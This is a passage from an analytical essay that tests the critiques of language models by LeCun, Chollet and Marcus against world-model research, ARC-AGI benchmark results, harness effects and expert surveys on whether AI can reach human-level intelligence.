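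Someone who needs to get a sofa through a narrow door can imagine turning it on its side before lifting it. LeCun thinks language models can't properly plan ahead like this because they lack a world model, a way to predict how their actions would change the world. He wants machines that predict the results of many possible actions and then choose the best one.

LeCun doubts that text contains enough information to build such a model. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data, in the form of text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison gives his view some support, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn to reason and plan.

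LeCun also argued in 2023 that errors build up as a model writes. Suppose each new word has a 1 percent chance of ruining the answer beyond recovery. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still good is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 percent for 100 words and less than 1 percent for 500. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption is doubtful because models can now detect a mistake and try another approach, so most wrong words don't ruin the answer.

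V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, is an example of the approach he prefers to language models. They first trained a network to predict the missing parts of clips from more than a million hours of video. It predicted a summary of what was missing, not every pixel, so it could learn that a dropped cup falls without predicting the shape of each splash. They then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how an arm's movements change a scene. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the system predicted the results of many possible movements, made the one that seemed to lead closest to the goal, and planned again. Meta reported that robots succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects.

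This is planning with a world model, but the tasks were simple. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, agrees with LeCun that text leaves out much of the common sense a robot needs. The report adds that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, which is presumably why V-JEPA 2 needed the robot recordings. It also mentions good work on using language models to plan robots' actions, so LeCun's approach is not the only one.

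LeCun's predictions about language models have sometimes been too pessimistic. In a January 2022 interview, he said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if someone pushes the table, but that no text explains this. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. He had underestimated how much models could learn about the physical world from text, though answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move one.

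In March 2025, LeCun described language models as systems with a gigantic memory that can't invent solutions to new problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. If so, LeCun's description doesn't fit that model. LeCun also predicted in January 2025 that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. It is too early to judge that prediction. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models.

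### Chollet: learning new tasks efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knew and how much experience it needed. He therefore doesn't think a chess program that has played millions of games is more intelligent than someone who learned the rules last week, even if the program beats them. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the AI industry's focus on ever larger models blurred the line between memorized skills and general intelligence.

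His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles meant to test for the difference. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answers to others doesn't help much. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognizing objects.

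Chollet proposes program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns the first grid in each example into the second. The search can be enormous, since 100 basic operations allow 10 billion possible sequences of five. Chollet therefore wants to use neural networks to guess which programs are worth trying. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that he hopes to turn this into a new branch of machine learning that is more efficient than deep learning.

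In 2024, Chollet doubted that larger language models alone would ever do well on ARC. He was right about some very large models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, still did far worse than people, according to The Decoder. The models that did well had learned to work through a problem step by step before answering, which Chollet considers a different approach.

### How quickly the ARC scores rose

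OpenAI's o3 was the first model of this kind to do well on the original test, ARC-AGI-1. Chollet called its score "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, a different kind of test, a year later.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on which levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes compared with human players. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. When the test came out, Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that no leading model had reached 1 percent.

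| Test | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 0% (GPT-3) |
| | 2024 | 5% (GPT-4o) |
| | December 2024 | 75.7% (o3), or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | About 3% |
| | December 2025 | 40–50% |
| | September 2026 | 95% (GPT-6 Astra, in a table by OpenAI) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard setup) |

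In a Fast Company article quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet predicted that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise as they had on ARC-AGI-2, but that raising them would be harder and more expensive. The best score did rise, from almost nothing to 62.7 percent in about six months, but this doesn't seem to have taken any longer than it did on ARC-AGI-2.

### Cost, memory and practice

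Astra's best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human players received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $26,000 would pay for people to attempt about 2,000 games. The difference in cost is a good reason to prefer people for now, but prices can fall, and the price of a method doesn't show whether it is intelligent.

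The software that connects a model to a game, called a harness, also makes a large difference to the score. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, using features OpenAI designed for its own models, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent, at a cost of about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent, 34 points higher than its best standard result, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

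ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But people playing the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so it seems reasonable to let a model do this too. The same two features only tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached 7.8 percent on the standard harness, so most of the difference between the two models must come from the models themselves.

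Other companies have built harnesses. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its software. The company ran this test itself, so the score can be compared with Opus 5's official 30.2 percent only if both runs used the same games.

Reliability is a stronger objection. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort, 17.5 percent with low effort and 62.7 percent with maximum effort, so its score fell when it reasoned a little. Its scores hardly varied once it could keep its reasoning, which suggests that most of the variation came from poor notes. But the games are unusually predictable. As ARC Prize says, the same action always has the same result and every game has a fixed goal, which is not true of most jobs. Marcus still describes current AI as an unpredictable, "jagged" mess, and a high score on these games doesn't show that he is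 wrong.

For Chollet, the most important question is how much practice the models had. The Fast Company article includes the complaint that AI companies did well on ARC-AGI-2 through "preemptive brute forcing", which means trying to anticipate every possible task. A company can generate thousands of similar puzzles and reward a model for solving them. A good score is then weaker evidence of how well the model would learn something really new, even if the model hasn't seen the actual answers, which some models had on SWE-bench.

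ARC-AGI-3 makes this strategy harder, because a player has to learn each game while playing it. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. But with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn new games efficiently, at least games of this kind. A defender of Chollet's definition could point out that Astra's training gave it far more prior experience than any person has. But people also come to the games with years of experience, and it is not obvious how to compare the two.

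### Refuting a critic or adopting the remedy

Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Another listed the order in which to extend and shorten parts of a mechanism. In a separate test that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote programs to solve the maze and then to handle combat and patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game.

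All three critics could claim this as a success. The notes consist of explicit symbols, as Marcus recommends. The programs predict the results of actions, as LeCun wants, and Astra wrote them to fit a new task, which is close to Chollet's program synthesis. Marcus has done so. On Physics Forums, gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as calling Astra's use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating". A few months earlier, Marcus (2026) had said the same about AI companies' use of harnesses and symbolic tools in general.

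Astra supports him if he meant only that AI systems would have to use symbols somewhere, but this is a weak claim, since language models have always produced symbols. Astra is evidence against him if he meant that engineers would have to build symbolic reasoning into a system because networks can't learn it. It seems to have developed its notation through training, and it used the notation on the standard harness without running any code. OpenAI hasn't published how Astra works inside, so this isn't certain.

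Astra's success in these games is compatible with LeCun's claim that planning requires a world model, because Astra may have one. The experiments with Othello had already suggested that a network can learn to represent a board just by predicting moves. But LeCun also says that systems like GPT can't learn good world models without a different design, and Astra's success is evidence against that. The evidence is weaker for the physical world, which is less orderly than a grid.

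The term "current methods" is hard to define. In *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, AI Impacts defines them as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and admits that this isn't precise. In 2020, a language model was a network that had learned to predict text. Companies now also train models by trial and error, rewarding them for solving problems, let them search for answers at length, and give them tools such as calculators and programming languages. None of these ideas was new. AlphaZero had combined learning from reward with search in 2017, and computers have run programs since the 1940s. Astra may therefore be a product of methods known in 2020 by AI Impacts' definition, although the change from o3 onward was a new approach by Chollet's standards.

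Critics can avoid this problem by specifying a date and a method. The claim "No network that only predicts text will match people" is clear, and nothing described here refutes it, but it no longer applies to the leading systems. The claim "No system that companies build by extending language models will match people" does apply to them, but the ARC scores make it less plausible than it was in early 2025. The critics often use the first claim when they say they were right and the second when they predict what will fail next.

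### From failed methods to a general doubt

Someone could argue from AI's failures that no computer can ever think. On this argument, symbolic AI and expert systems didn't produce human intelligence, and language models won't either, so probably no program ever will. Campero and colleagues call this a pessimistic induction. The name comes from the philosophy of science, where some people argue that today's theories are probably false because most successful past theories turned out to be false.

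Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a goal is impossible when each attempt would otherwise have had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that no computer could match human intelligence, and that if one could, each new approach has a 10 percent chance of working. If five approaches then fail, the person should raise the chance of impossibility only to about 63 percent, because five failures would happen 59 percent of the time even if human-level AI were possible (0.9⁵ is about 0.59). If each approach instead had a 50 percent chance of working, five failures would happen only about 3 percent of the time, and the chance of impossibility would rise to about 97 percent.

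The failures therefore count much more against optimists like Herbert Simon, who expected quick success, than against anyone who expected a long search. The calculation also overstates the argument's strength by treating the approaches as unrelated. Most of them had to run on computers far less powerful than today's, so they may have failed partly for the same reason. They also had some success. Symbolic programs became very good at chess, and language models learned to translate sentences that had defeated earlier programs. Each new approach could do something its predecessors couldn't, which we wouldn't expect if they had all reached the same limit.

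Marcus, LeCun and Chollet point out what is wrong with one method so that engineers will try another. This makes sense only if another method might work, so they don't use the pessimistic induction.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

In early 2025, two surveys asked experts questions that are easy to confuse. One was part of the AAAI report. The other, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), is about computer systems that have experiences.

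| | AAAI | Caviola and Saad |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 475, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and about 20% were students | 67, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and people who study digital minds |
| Question | How likely is it that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI? | How likely is it that digital minds are possible in principle? |
| Result | 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | The median answer was 90%, and the mean was 86.4% |

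Someone can consistently doubt that current approaches will succeed and still think another kind of computer system could. The AAAI report says there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that match people. Many of its respondents seem to share Marcus's view. Of those who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

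But the surveys don't show that the same experts hold both views, since different people took part. The questions also differed. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so their result concerns consciousness rather than performance.

Both surveys have weaknesses. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Caviola and Saad say that they probably reached too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important, so their 90 percent isn't a good estimate of what experts in general believe. One participant also complained that "possible in principle" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature. The AAAI respondents were judging the approaches of early 2025, before most of the progress on ARC, when the best models scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

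The Decoder reports that the AAAI researchers also named long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of particular events as weaknesses of current systems. Continuous learning is especially important to Chollet's argument. A person who learns a game one day still knows it the next, but a language model usually has to rely on its notes because its network doesn't change as it plays.

### What has to be missing

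Marcus, LeCun and Chollet each assume that human-level intelligence requires the ingredient they name. This assumption is most plausible for Chollet, because a machine that couldn't learn new tasks would fail at many things people do. It is less clear that a machine needs explicit symbols or a separate world model. Deep Blue matched the best human chess players without playing as they do, and a machine might plan or generalize well enough by some other method.

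Critics also have to show that further training won't give language models the missing ingredient. A list of current mistakes can't establish this, as Marcus's experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows. The example of the copying network is better evidence because it includes a reason for the mistake. Critics would need a similar explanation for models that now learn from rewards, write programs and keep notes.

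Marcus, LeCun and Chollet place their hopes in other methods, so they assume that some program could supply what today's language models lack. They haven't proved this, since none of them has yet built a machine that matches people. If one of them did, that would refute the claim that no computer could perform as well as people do.
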